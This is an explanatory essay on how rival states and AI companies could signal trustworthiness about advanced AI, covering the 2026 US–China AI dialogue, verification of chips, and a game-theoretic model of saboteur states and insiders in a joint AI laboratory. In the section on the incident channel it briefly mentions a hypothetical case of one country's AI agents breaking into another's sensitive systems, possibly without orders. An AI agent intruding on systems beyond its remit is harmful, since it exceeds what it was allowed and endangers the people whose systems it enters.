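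The study also warned that signals involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security. For example, a developer that publishes tests showing that its model refuses to help design weapons may reveal how much information about weapons the model contains.

Foreign governments may treat a company's conduct as evidence about its home state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers, reacting to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. The Pentagon has since made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the link harder to dismiss. A cautious company may improve a rival's opinion of the United States, but it cannot bind the American government, which could buy the same capability from a competitor.

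### What the United States could promise now

Besides escrow and other speculative ideas, Patell and Guest propose measures that the United States could begin soon. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how they intend an AI system to behave. The United States has already promised to follow this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

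Adding a rule to a model's specification takes almost no effort, and developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably. Most of the value would come from making the rule harder to remove. The government could require audits whenever an agency removed it, limit who may use the altered model, and allow changes to the specification only through a public process. An official who wanted to use AI against another country would then have to get past more people. Patell and Guest call the resulting tied-hands cost minor but not zero. They expect even less from spending on research into making models obey their specifications, because companies and governments want obedient models anyway.

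Another proposal concerns *special access programs*, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. For some of these programs, the defence secretary can leave information out of reports to Congress and brief only the two senior members and two staff of each relevant committee. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exemption for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest that the Pentagon declare it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that the official in charge of defence policy take part in diplomacy about them.

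The declaration alone would be close to cheap talk. A change in the law would tie the government's hands somewhat, but a rival could read the statute but not attend the classified briefings. To be reassured, it would have to believe that officials were obeying the law and that Congress would object to what it heard.

Patell and Guest also want Congress to have more say over *first strikes*, meaning nuclear or non-nuclear attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its approval. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state.

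The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no service members and be over within a week. Covert action is another gap, because although the president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before it begins, exceptions for extraordinary circumstances could keep most of their members uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest setting firm deadlines or abolishing the rule that lets a president renew the secrecy after 180 days.

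They accept that each measure would probably be inadequate alone and hope that several together would be enough. Whether they would be enough depends on whether the measures would fail together. Suppose that each of three measures has a 30% chance of stopping an aggressive government from exploiting its advantage. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if all three rely on the same majority in Congress to stand up to the president, the chance may be little more than 30%.

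In the earlier example, a rival attacked if it saw more than a 20% chance that the other side was aggressive. Three independent measures would raise that threshold to about 58%, but only to about 29% if they all worked or all failed together. A rival deciding how much to rely on American institutions would therefore care less about the number of safeguards than about whether one determined president could defeat them all.

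Some Americans may object to making any concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be making them for its own benefit, because a preventive war with a nearly equal power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They note that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

### The US–China dialogue

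The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the governments' nearly identical announcements, though the White House wrote "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

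Agreeing to talk is weak evidence of good intent, because a government that wants to cooperate will attend, and so will one that wants to find out how advanced its rival is or to delay new restrictions. What the two sides share in the talks could become more informative. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected them to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But a government could share its routine methods and withhold its best ones, and its partner might never know.

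The incident channel has more promise, although its rules are unclear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that ten days before the November talks were due to resume, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, wanted the two sides to agree on which events they must report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

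The channel is meant for cases like one the researcher Christopher LaRoche described, in which AI agents from one country break into sensitive systems in the other. He wrote that it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack.

Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50% chance that such an intrusion was an accident. It expects a government to send a prompt warning in 80% of accidents, and a government that had ordered the intrusion to send a false warning 40% of the time. A warning then raises that estimate from 50% to 67%, and silence lowers it to 25%. Without a channel for warnings, silence would be much weaker evidence that the intrusion was deliberate. Each government that agrees to a channel accepts a small tied-hands cost, because it will look worse if an incident happens and it says nothing.

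A warning would be more convincing if it came with the agents' instructions and activity logs, which a deliberate attacker would not want to hand over. An honest government might hesitate too, because the logs could expose its technology. This is the conflict between transparency and security that CSET described.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower pledge that humans would control decisions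 to use nuclear weapons.

A public promise to keep humans in charge of military AI can constrain a leader only if others could recognise a breach. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nor has either said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. An outsider would see the strike but not how the decision was made. Both governments also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, whatever they intend towards each other, so for now the promise is weak evidence of benign intent.

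### What either side has given up

In these exchanges, neither government announced it would give up a weapon, a model, a research programme or any computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported warm gestures in Shenzhen but no major breakthrough. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

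The chip restrictions do not prove that the United States is hostile, because a trustworthy but frightened government might well restrict a rival's chips. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as protection against dangerous Chinese models. But an aggressive government would also restrict a rival's chips, so the restrictions may lower Chinese trust for the same reason that weapons do in Kydd's model of an arms race.

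Larger concessions looked unlikely in November 2026. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

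The two governments set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days earlier, Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared requirement could produce better evidence than a general discussion of risk, provided each side let the other see whether its developers had met it.

### A company's pledge and its rival's match

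In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. The sequence resembles the start of GRIT.

These pledges tied the companies' hands only weakly, since the main penalty for backing out would be public criticism. The penalty would grow once evaluators were at work, because they could notice broken promises and might resign in protest. How much they could reveal would depend on the terms of their work. Evaluators who see only finished products learn less than those who can examine models in training, and evaluators whom the company can dismiss or silence are less useful to outsiders. A company with something to hide would resist strict terms the most, so outsiders would learn more from a company's acceptance of them than from its pledge.

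OpenAI's pledge is probably weaker evidence of its intentions than Anthropic's. Once one company makes such a promise, its main rival looks bad if it refuses, so even a reluctant rival has reason to match it. Anthropic could also have had commercial motives, since customers and regulators may favour a company that accepts scrutiny. Neither pledge shows that the company has given an evaluator access. Outsiders would need to know who the evaluators were, what they could examine and whether they were free to publish their findings.

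Even if both companies kept their word, we could infer little about states. Anthropic and OpenAI answer to the same government, which can investigate them, enforce their contracts and pass laws that bind both. Their employees can move from one to the other, and anyone can buy and test their public products. No court or regulator has comparable power over the United States and China.

Companies also have less at stake than governments. A company that admits evaluators while its rival cheats may lose customers, but a state in the same position could fear for its survival. Cooperation requires more trust when betrayal would be worse, so companies might reciprocate at a level of trust too low for governments to do the same. Governments could still learn from companies' experience whether evaluators can work inside a laboratory without leaking its secrets.

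### What outsiders can check today

When others can check a promise, they don't have to rely only on the reputation of whoever made it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that states could use to monitor AI work on thousands of advanced chips. Some use the chips' own security features or separate devices attached to the chips, while others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They think using several largely independent approaches could catch what one missed, but many of the tools still need development and testing.

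Patell and Guest draw on this work when they distinguish claims about models a rival knows about from the claim that no other models exist. They also cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, on why negative claims are particularly hard to verify. The table applies these distinctions to the promises described above.

| Claim | What an outsider can do today | What remains uncertain |
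|---|---|---|
| A developer has told its model to respect sovereignty | Read the published specification and test the public model | Whether the government uses a different version |
| A known model will not help design a decisive weapon | Test it, if the developer grants access | Whether the tests missed something, or someone later altered the model |
| No secret advanced model exists | Look for large data centres | Whether one is hidden, or a known one is doing undeclared work |
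| A human approved a military strike | Very little | Who or what made the decision |

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence that nothing is hidden. If a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret data centre, and its search would find such a centre 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. That reduction might be enough for a modest agreement, but not for one in which a single hidden model could be disastrous.

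*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are proposed mechanisms that would operate on the chips that run an AI system and could prevent the system from having certain capabilities. Patell and Guest report that the proposal's developers estimate the technology might take several more years.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

States that cannot check what happens in each other's laboratories could build advanced AI in a shared one. Proposals for such a laboratory differ mainly in how much it would do and whether it would admit rivals.

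*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, describes, among other institutions, a joint AI safety project that would give leading scientists access to computing power and advanced models. The project resembles CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would not need to control all advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes much further, proposing that member countries forbid advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure, jointly supported institution. The main AI powers would all have to join, because any that stayed out could continue development alone.

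Another approach starts with allies. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar consider the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States initially held a majority stake, which made it easier to bring in partners without losing control. The Soviet Union stayed out and later helped found a separate satellite organisation. An AI laboratory on this model would be easier to start than one that included China, but it could alarm China, much as NATO enlargement alarmed Russia.

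Rival states have no publicly known joint laboratory for advanced AI, and the agreements that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 did not include one. Rivals do share other large scientific projects, such as ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France whose members include China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Members supply much of the reactor as finished components, which their partners can measure and test before installation.

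## Which signals a saboteur in a joint AI laboratory would not send

Partners in a joint AI laboratory could not test every contribution as thoroughly as ITER's partners test a reactor component, so they would have to rely partly on how much they trusted the member that made it. A saboteur, meaning a state that joins and covertly damages or alters the shared product, would try to earn that trust too. Rival states have never run such a laboratory, so nobody has observed which signals a saboteur would avoid. The theory of costly signals suggests some answers, but these are deduced from assumptions about what honest and dishonest members want.

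A saboteur might want the joint model to fail so that its own national model pulls ahead, or it might want the joint model to serve its interests in ways its partners would not accept. In either case, it must first join the laboratory and look like an ordinary member.

### What inspection would have to achieve

Suppose that trusted membership is worth 10 to an honest state. A saboteur cares less about the model working, so it values membership at only 4, but it gains another 20 if it tampers successfully. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) If the laboratory charges an entry fee and checks nothing, an honest state will pay up to 10 and a saboteur up to 24. A saboteur will therefore pay any fee that an honest state would pay, so paying is no evidence of honesty.

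Now let the signal be accepting inspection, which costs each member 2. A member that the inspectors find guilty loses all its benefits, including anything it gained by tampering, and pays a penalty of 30. The inspectors catch a tampering member with probability d and wrongly find a well-behaved one guilty with probability q. On average, the honest state then gets

10(1 − q) − 30q − 2 = 8 − 40q.

A saboteur that joins without tampering gets 4(1 − q) − 30q − 2, or 2 − 34q. If it tampers, it gets 24(1 − d) − 30d − 2, or 22 − 54d. A state that stays out gets 0.

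| Detection (d) | False alarms (q) | Honest state | Saboteur that behaves | Saboteur that tampers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 | Both join, and the saboteur tampers |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 1.3 | −15.8 | Both join, and the saboteur behaves |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 4 | −1.4 | −15.8 | Only the honest state joins |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | −2 | −6.5 | −15.8 | Neither joins |

Weak inspection achieves very little, because the saboteur accepts it and tampers anyway. Better detection makes the laboratory safer without revealing who the saboteur is. With q at 0.02, the saboteur refrains from tampering once d passes about 0.38, but would tamper if the inspectors left.

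In the third row, accepting inspection proves that a state is honest, but only because the inspectors make more mistakes. The extra false alarms reduce the two states' expected payoffs by similar amounts, which is enough to keep the saboteur out because it was already much closer to preferring not to join. This is a wasteful way to separate them, since one honest member in ten loses its place and gives up 30 for nothing.

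An entry fee also keeps the saboteur out, at less expense. With d at 0.7 and q at 0.02, a fee of 3 leaves the honest state with 4.2 and the saboteur with −1.7, so only the honest state joins. Without inspection, the fee was useless because the saboteur could recover it by tampering. When inspection makes tampering unprofitable, the saboteur gets only a membership it does not much want in return for the fee.

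If the threat of a penalty keeps saboteurs out, only honest states join, and any member the inspectors find guilty has been wrongly accused. Partners who realized this would hesitate to impose the penalty, and a saboteur that expected them to hesitate would join after all. The members would therefore have to make the penalty automatic, knowing that it would usually fall on honest states.

The example also depends on the saboteur valuing ordinary membership less than the honest state does. If both valued it at 10, a saboteur that behaved would get the same benefit as an honest state, and no fee or false-alarm rate could keep out the saboteur without also keeping out the honest state. Inspection could still stop the saboteur from tampering, but if tampering were worth 200 instead of 20, the inspectors would have to catch about 86% of it rather than 38%.

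Partners may not need to know who is honest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model monitoring that sometimes misses cheating but never accuses an innocent state. They argue that with enough monitoring, neither side needs to trust the other. In the example, that means setting q at zero and d well above 0.38. A saboteur would still join but would have no reason to tamper while the monitoring lasted.

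### Money, staff and computing power

An honest state has good reason to contribute generously, because it will use the model that its contributions improve. A saboteur has at least as much reason if contributing gives it access. Offering a hundred engineers may even benefit the saboteur, since each one is another person inside the laboratory.

Partners could easily check whether a member had delivered what it promised. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because international institutions normally tell their members enough to show that nobody is misusing the shared resources. They point to the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with core interests of its members. But their finding is about what happens to the pooled resources, and even a full count of the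 chips would not show why a member had sent them.

A member can also exaggerate its sacrifice, for example by valuing ageing chips at their original price or counting staff it would have employed anyway. Contributions become informative only once inspection has made tampering unprofitable, and then they work as the entry fee does. NATO's conditions for candidates worked similarly, because the governments that the alliance wanted to keep out found them harder to meet.

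### Letting partners repeat the work

A member could give its partners what they need to reproduce its contributions independently and compare the results. This raises a saboteur's chance of being detected. It uses computing power and discloses some of an honest member's methods, but it also catches that member's mistakes and helps clear its name if something goes wrong later.

The partners would have to wait until the member had submitted its contributions before choosing which to repeat. Suppose that repeating a piece of work exposes tampering 90% of the time. If the partners repeat a third of all contributions, a saboteur that tampers with one of them runs a 30% risk of exposure, which is not enough to deter it in the example. To deter it, they would have to repeat about 43%. A large laboratory might find that too expensive for its main training runs, though not for smaller pieces of work.

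A saboteur could accept the principle and then withhold part of the material, citing secrecy. The partners would need to agree in advance on what a complete submission contains, and exclude from the model anything that fell short. A perfect match shows only that the member described its work accurately, and the work may still be unsound. Honest repetitions may also differ slightly, so the partners have to decide how large a difference counts as suspicious. A strict standard raises q, while a lenient one lowers d.

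### Letting partners assign staff

A member could nominate scientists and let the laboratory decide which posts they fill. An honest state can accept this if it cares about the whole model and the laboratory gives people posts they can do. But a specialist may still end up in a second-best post, and a rival might sideline the member's best people or place them where the rival can learn most from them.

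A saboteur loses control over where its people work. Suppose detection is weak, with d at 0.3 and q at 0.02, and only one post in four offers a chance to tamper. The saboteur can wait to see where its staff are posted, then tamper only if they have the chance. It gets 5.8 in the quarter of cases where it tampers and 1.3 in the rest, for an average of about 2.4. It tampers a quarter as often as before, and an entry fee of 3 is now enough to keep it out. If it could choose its own posts, the fee would have to be almost 6, which would leave the honest state with very little.

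The arrangement fails if the member nominates only people who will still follow secret orders, and can still contact one another, after the laboratory has separated them. Choosing from a long list of nominees, some proposed by universities rather than the government, would make this harder. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could signal restraint by appointing officials whose careers show a commitment to it. A member of a joint laboratory could likewise send scientists known for their independence. But Patell and Guest expect such appointments to be a weak signal on their own, because outsiders may not be able to tell what an appointee believes. Harack and colleagues add that monitoring people does not scale the way monitoring hardware does, and may never provide the same certainty.

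### Protecting nationals who report wrongdoing

A state that ordered its scientists to tamper would have to trust every one of them to keep quiet. If five of its nationals knew, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In the example, that alone is just enough to deter the saboteur. The chance would be much lower if the five shared the same loyalties or fears.

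An honest government can gain from protecting employees who report wrongdoing, because they may expose a colleague who is working for someone else. It also takes on risks, because employees may report each other out of spite, reveal unrelated secrets, or embarrass the government over something minor. False reports would do less harm if the laboratory treated each report as a reason to inspect rather than as proof.

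A government can easily fake this signal by passing a strong law to protect whistleblowers while privately threatening to harm their relatives. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that a state can show its laws, and even cases in which it enforced them, but can hardly prove that it takes no hidden action to undermine them.

Protection for whistleblowers is more convincing when their home government cannot withdraw it. Another member state could promise residence to anyone who reports in good faith and to their family. The laboratory could pay salaries and pensions itself, so that scientists who report do not lose their income. A saboteur would dislike these terms much more than a domestic law protecting whistleblowers. Some honest governments would also dislike them, since the offer might tempt their best scientists to emigrate.

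### Chips and deposits held abroad

A larger penalty can make up for inspectors catching little. With d at 0.3 and q at 0.02, raising the penalty from 30 to above 46 makes the saboteur behave, and the honest state still gets about 6.9. A promise to pay may be worthless once a state leaves the laboratory, so the partners would want to hold something valuable beforehand, as in the theory of deposits.

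A member could also hold chips abroad, as Patell and Guest suggest for the United States. It could house part of its national stock in a country over which it has little influence and still train and run its models there remotely. If the member broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

An honest state mainly gives up control. The host might spy on its work or cut off its access during an unrelated quarrel. The state could also lose the chips if the inspectors wrongly find it guilty of sabotage. A saboteur faces the same risks, and it also loses the chips whenever the inspectors catch it.

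Harack and colleagues observe that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever resources are on its territory. A member that offers to host the laboratory's main data centre is therefore asking its partners to put their chips at risk, however generous the offer looks. A member that puts its own chips in a neutral country accepts a risk itself, since it could lose them if it left the agreement.

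A government could fake the sacrifice by sending chips it was about to replace. Even good chips lose value as better ones appear. If a member deposits chips worth 60 and they lose 30% of their value in a year, they are then worth 42, less than the 46 needed to deter the saboteur, so the member would have to keep adding new ones. The partners also need to value the chips by how much their loss would hurt the owner, because a state with ten times as many at home would hardly notice it.

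A deposit just large enough to deter tampering does not reveal which states are honest, but a very large one could. At the same error rates, a saboteur would refuse to join with more than 96 at stake, while an honest state would still gain on average with up to 390 at stake. But governments probably do not decide by average gains. Few would accept a 2% chance of losing 100 for a membership worth 10, even if they were honest.

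### Closing a rival national programme

A state that damages the joint model gains most if it has another model to fall back on. If a member closed its own advanced AI programme, tampering would weaken the only advanced model it had. An honest state that expects the joint model to be good may be glad to stop paying for two programmes. But it would have no backup if the laboratory broke up or another member turned out to be the saboteur.

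A government that closed its AI programme might also lose a good deal that has nothing to do with the rivalry. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit military competition without giving up the valuable civilian ones. A government might reasonably refuse to close a programme that also served its hospitals and industry. The laboratory could ask it to stop training only the most advanced models, but then the partners would have to check which models the limit covered.

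A saboteur could close its programme in public and continue it elsewhere, or count on a friendly state's programme. Its partners would find it hard to prove that no such programme exists, and most proposals for doing so rely on counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring chip factories, and then monitor them with cameras or secure devices on the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses agreements that set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and that require verification of everything above it. It assesses only whether the technology could work, not the objections about sovereignty that might decide whether a government would allow the search.

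Counting chips can at least limit the size of a hidden programme. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors account for 950,000, a secret programme can use no more than 50,000 of them. Harack and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning but warn that secret chip production would make the total wrong. Whether 50,000 is too many depends on how much a state could do with them, which would increase as training methods improve. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes hardware-based monitoring as promising, but as a long-term goal that needs sustained cooperation between states.

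A state could also reopen a closed programme, because its scientists would still know how to build such models. Closure would mainly give the partners warning, since restarting takes time. An honest state would probably want to close its programme in stages as the joint model proved itself, and its partners should not take this as a sign of bad faith.

### Relying on the joint model at home

A member could commit itself to using the joint model in its own ministries, power grid or armed forces. An honest state joined in order to do this, but a saboteur would be relying on a model it had damaged. Suppose that this reliance would reduce a tampering member's hoped-for gain of 20 by 15. With q at 0.02, the detection rate needed to deter it falls from about 38% to about 15%, so even the weak inspection in the first row of the table would be enough.

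A government's reliance on the joint model reassures its partners only if the reliance is real. The government could announce that it had adopted the model, use it for routine paperwork and run another system where mistakes would matter. It could also rely on the model only for tasks it knew the sabotage did not affect. Partners would learn more if they chose the uses themselves and could confirm which model was running. They are unlikely to get such access to a foreign army's systems, but access to those of a power grid or a tax office may be more realistic.

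Partners should want a state both to close its national programme and to rely on the joint model, because each signal is weaker without the other. A state that keeps a rival model in reserve can drop the joint one as soon as trouble appears, so it risks little by relying on it. A state that has closed its programme but does not use the joint model for anything important has little to lose from damaging it.

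Members have to decide whom to admit before there is a model to rely on, so at that stage a government can only promise to rely on it. Once the model exists, an honest government may still hesitate, because it cannot be sure that nobody else has tampered with the model. Refusal to use the model in the first months therefore reveals little. Refusal is more suspicious if other members have used the model safely for years and one government still keeps it away from everything that government values.

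### When an honest state refuses

The most serious honest reason to refuse these signals is the need for secrecy. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can open itself to monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also help the other side in a war or an arms race. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or pick out targets. An agreement has to reveal enough to assure one side without making the other unsafe, and for some weapons no level of monitoring can do both.

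In the laboratory example, if the false-alarm rate is 2%, an honest state will accept inspection only if it loses less than 9.2 by being inspected. The saboteur refrains from tampering only if the inspectors catch at least 38% of tampering. If inspection that thorough would expose secrets worth more than 9.2, the partners cannot have a laboratory that is both safe and acceptable to honest members.

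Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide, in their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

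Iraq shows the danger of treating refusal as proof of guilt. Because it obstructed inspectors, they could never reassure other governments that it had ended its weapons programmes, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

The trade-off should be milder inside a joint laboratory than in these cases, at least for work that members intend to share. When partners repeat a member's contribution, they learn the method behind something it has already handed over, whereas searching for a secret national programme could expose military sites and intelligence agencies. Refusing to let partners repeat shared work is therefore more suspicious than refusing to admit them to a national laboratory.

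New tools could make honest refusals rarer. Harack and colleagues describe *confidential computing*, in which a computer runs an agreed test on a secret model without showing the model to the tester or the test material to the model's owner. Some recent AI chips support it. An inspected state may prefer this to human inspectors, who could memorise or pass on what they see, though its partners may trust an automated test somewhat less. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) also argues that such tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to give up their secrets.

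If these tools work, refusal will become stronger evidence that a partner is a saboteur. Suppose a state's trust in a partner is 0.6, and that half of honest states and 80% of saboteurs would refuse a certain inspection, citing secrecy. A refusal lowers trust only to 0.48. If a safer method cut refusals by honest states to 10%, and saboteurs refused as often as before, a refusal would lower trust to 0.16.

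Governments would first have to trust the tools, which might be easier if they had built them together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed and tested seismic methods in 1988 for checking compliance with a treaty that limited nuclear tests. Taking part in such a project is weak evidence of honesty, since a saboteur would also want to know how the tools work, but a government that helped build them would have one less excuse for rejecting them.

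### Lone insiders and outside spoilers

All these signals are evidence about a government, not about whether each of its scientists is honest or whether anyone outside the laboratory wants to ruin it. Suppose a trustworthy member sends 200 people, and each has a one in 2,000 chance per year of damaging the model for private reasons, such as money, ideology or a grudge. The chance that at least one does so in any year is almost 10%, whatever the government has signed, deposited or closed.

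Partners who discover the damage then have to decide whether the government ordered it. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, studied the same problem in peace talks, where extremists attack to convince one side that the moderates on the other cannot keep their word. They found that extremists are most likely to wreck the talks when the side they attack thinks the opposing moderates are strong, because people who believe the moderates could have stopped the attack conclude that the moderates chose not to. If the moderates look weak, an attack is less surprising and does less damage to trust.

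Bayes' rule gives this result, as it did for ambiguous incidents at a border. Suppose that trust is 0.7 and that an untrustworthy partner would let an attack through with probability 0.8. If a trustworthy partner is strong enough to reduce that probability to 0.2, an attack lowers trust to 0.37. If a trustworthy partner is weak and can only reduce the probability to 0.7, an attack lowers trust to 0.67.

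Kydd and Walter apply the model to Israel and the Palestinians. Hamas bombings in 1993 and 1994 did not stop the peace process, when most Israelis doubted that Yasser Arafat could control Hamas. In January 1996 Arafat won election in a landslide. Hamas attacked again within weeks, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May Israeli voters replaced the Labor government with a more hard-line one. *The Strategies of Terrorism*, their later article, explains that the election had made Arafat look able to crack down on Hamas, so the new attacks seemed to show that he was unwilling. The 1996 bombings also killed many more people than those of 1993, which may partly explain the different outcome.

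In a joint laboratory, a government known for controlling its scientists closely would get the most blame for sabotage by a lone insider. A state or group that wanted the laboratory to fail would have reason to cast suspicion on that government, because the accusation would be the most believable. Some reassuring gestures could make this worse. A member that shows how carefully it vets and supervises its staff also gives its partners reason to think they do nothing without its approval. If the laboratory assigns and supervises the staff instead, responsibility for a failure no longer falls on one government.

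The penalties in the inspection example are also too crude for such cases. If a member loses 30 whenever one of its nationals does damage, an honest government in effect faces more false alarms. Ten insider cases in a hundred would raise q from 0.02 to about 0.12 and cut the honest state's average gain from 7.2 to 3.2. The laboratory could reserve the full penalty for damage that a government ordered or concealed, but it would then need a way to find out which members had done so.

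How a member behaves after sabotage is discovered may be the best evidence available. An honest government wants to know who did the damage, and would lose relatively little by handing over the instructions it gave the suspect and letting investigators question colleagues. The same cooperation could be ruinous for a government that ordered the sabotage. Such a government might still offer a junior scientist and a selected set of records, so the investigators, not the government, would have to decide whom to question and what to read.

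*The Strategies of Terrorism* notes that the side under attack often cannot see how hard moderates on the other side tried to prevent the violence, and so judges them by whether attacks happen. It recommends outside monitoring to reduce this uncertainty. The Wye agreement of 1998 assigned the CIA to check Palestinian efforts against terrorism, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, signed it despite a series of Hamas attacks in the preceding months. A joint laboratory could similarly appoint inspectors who answer to no single member to report on each government's precautions before anything goes wrong.
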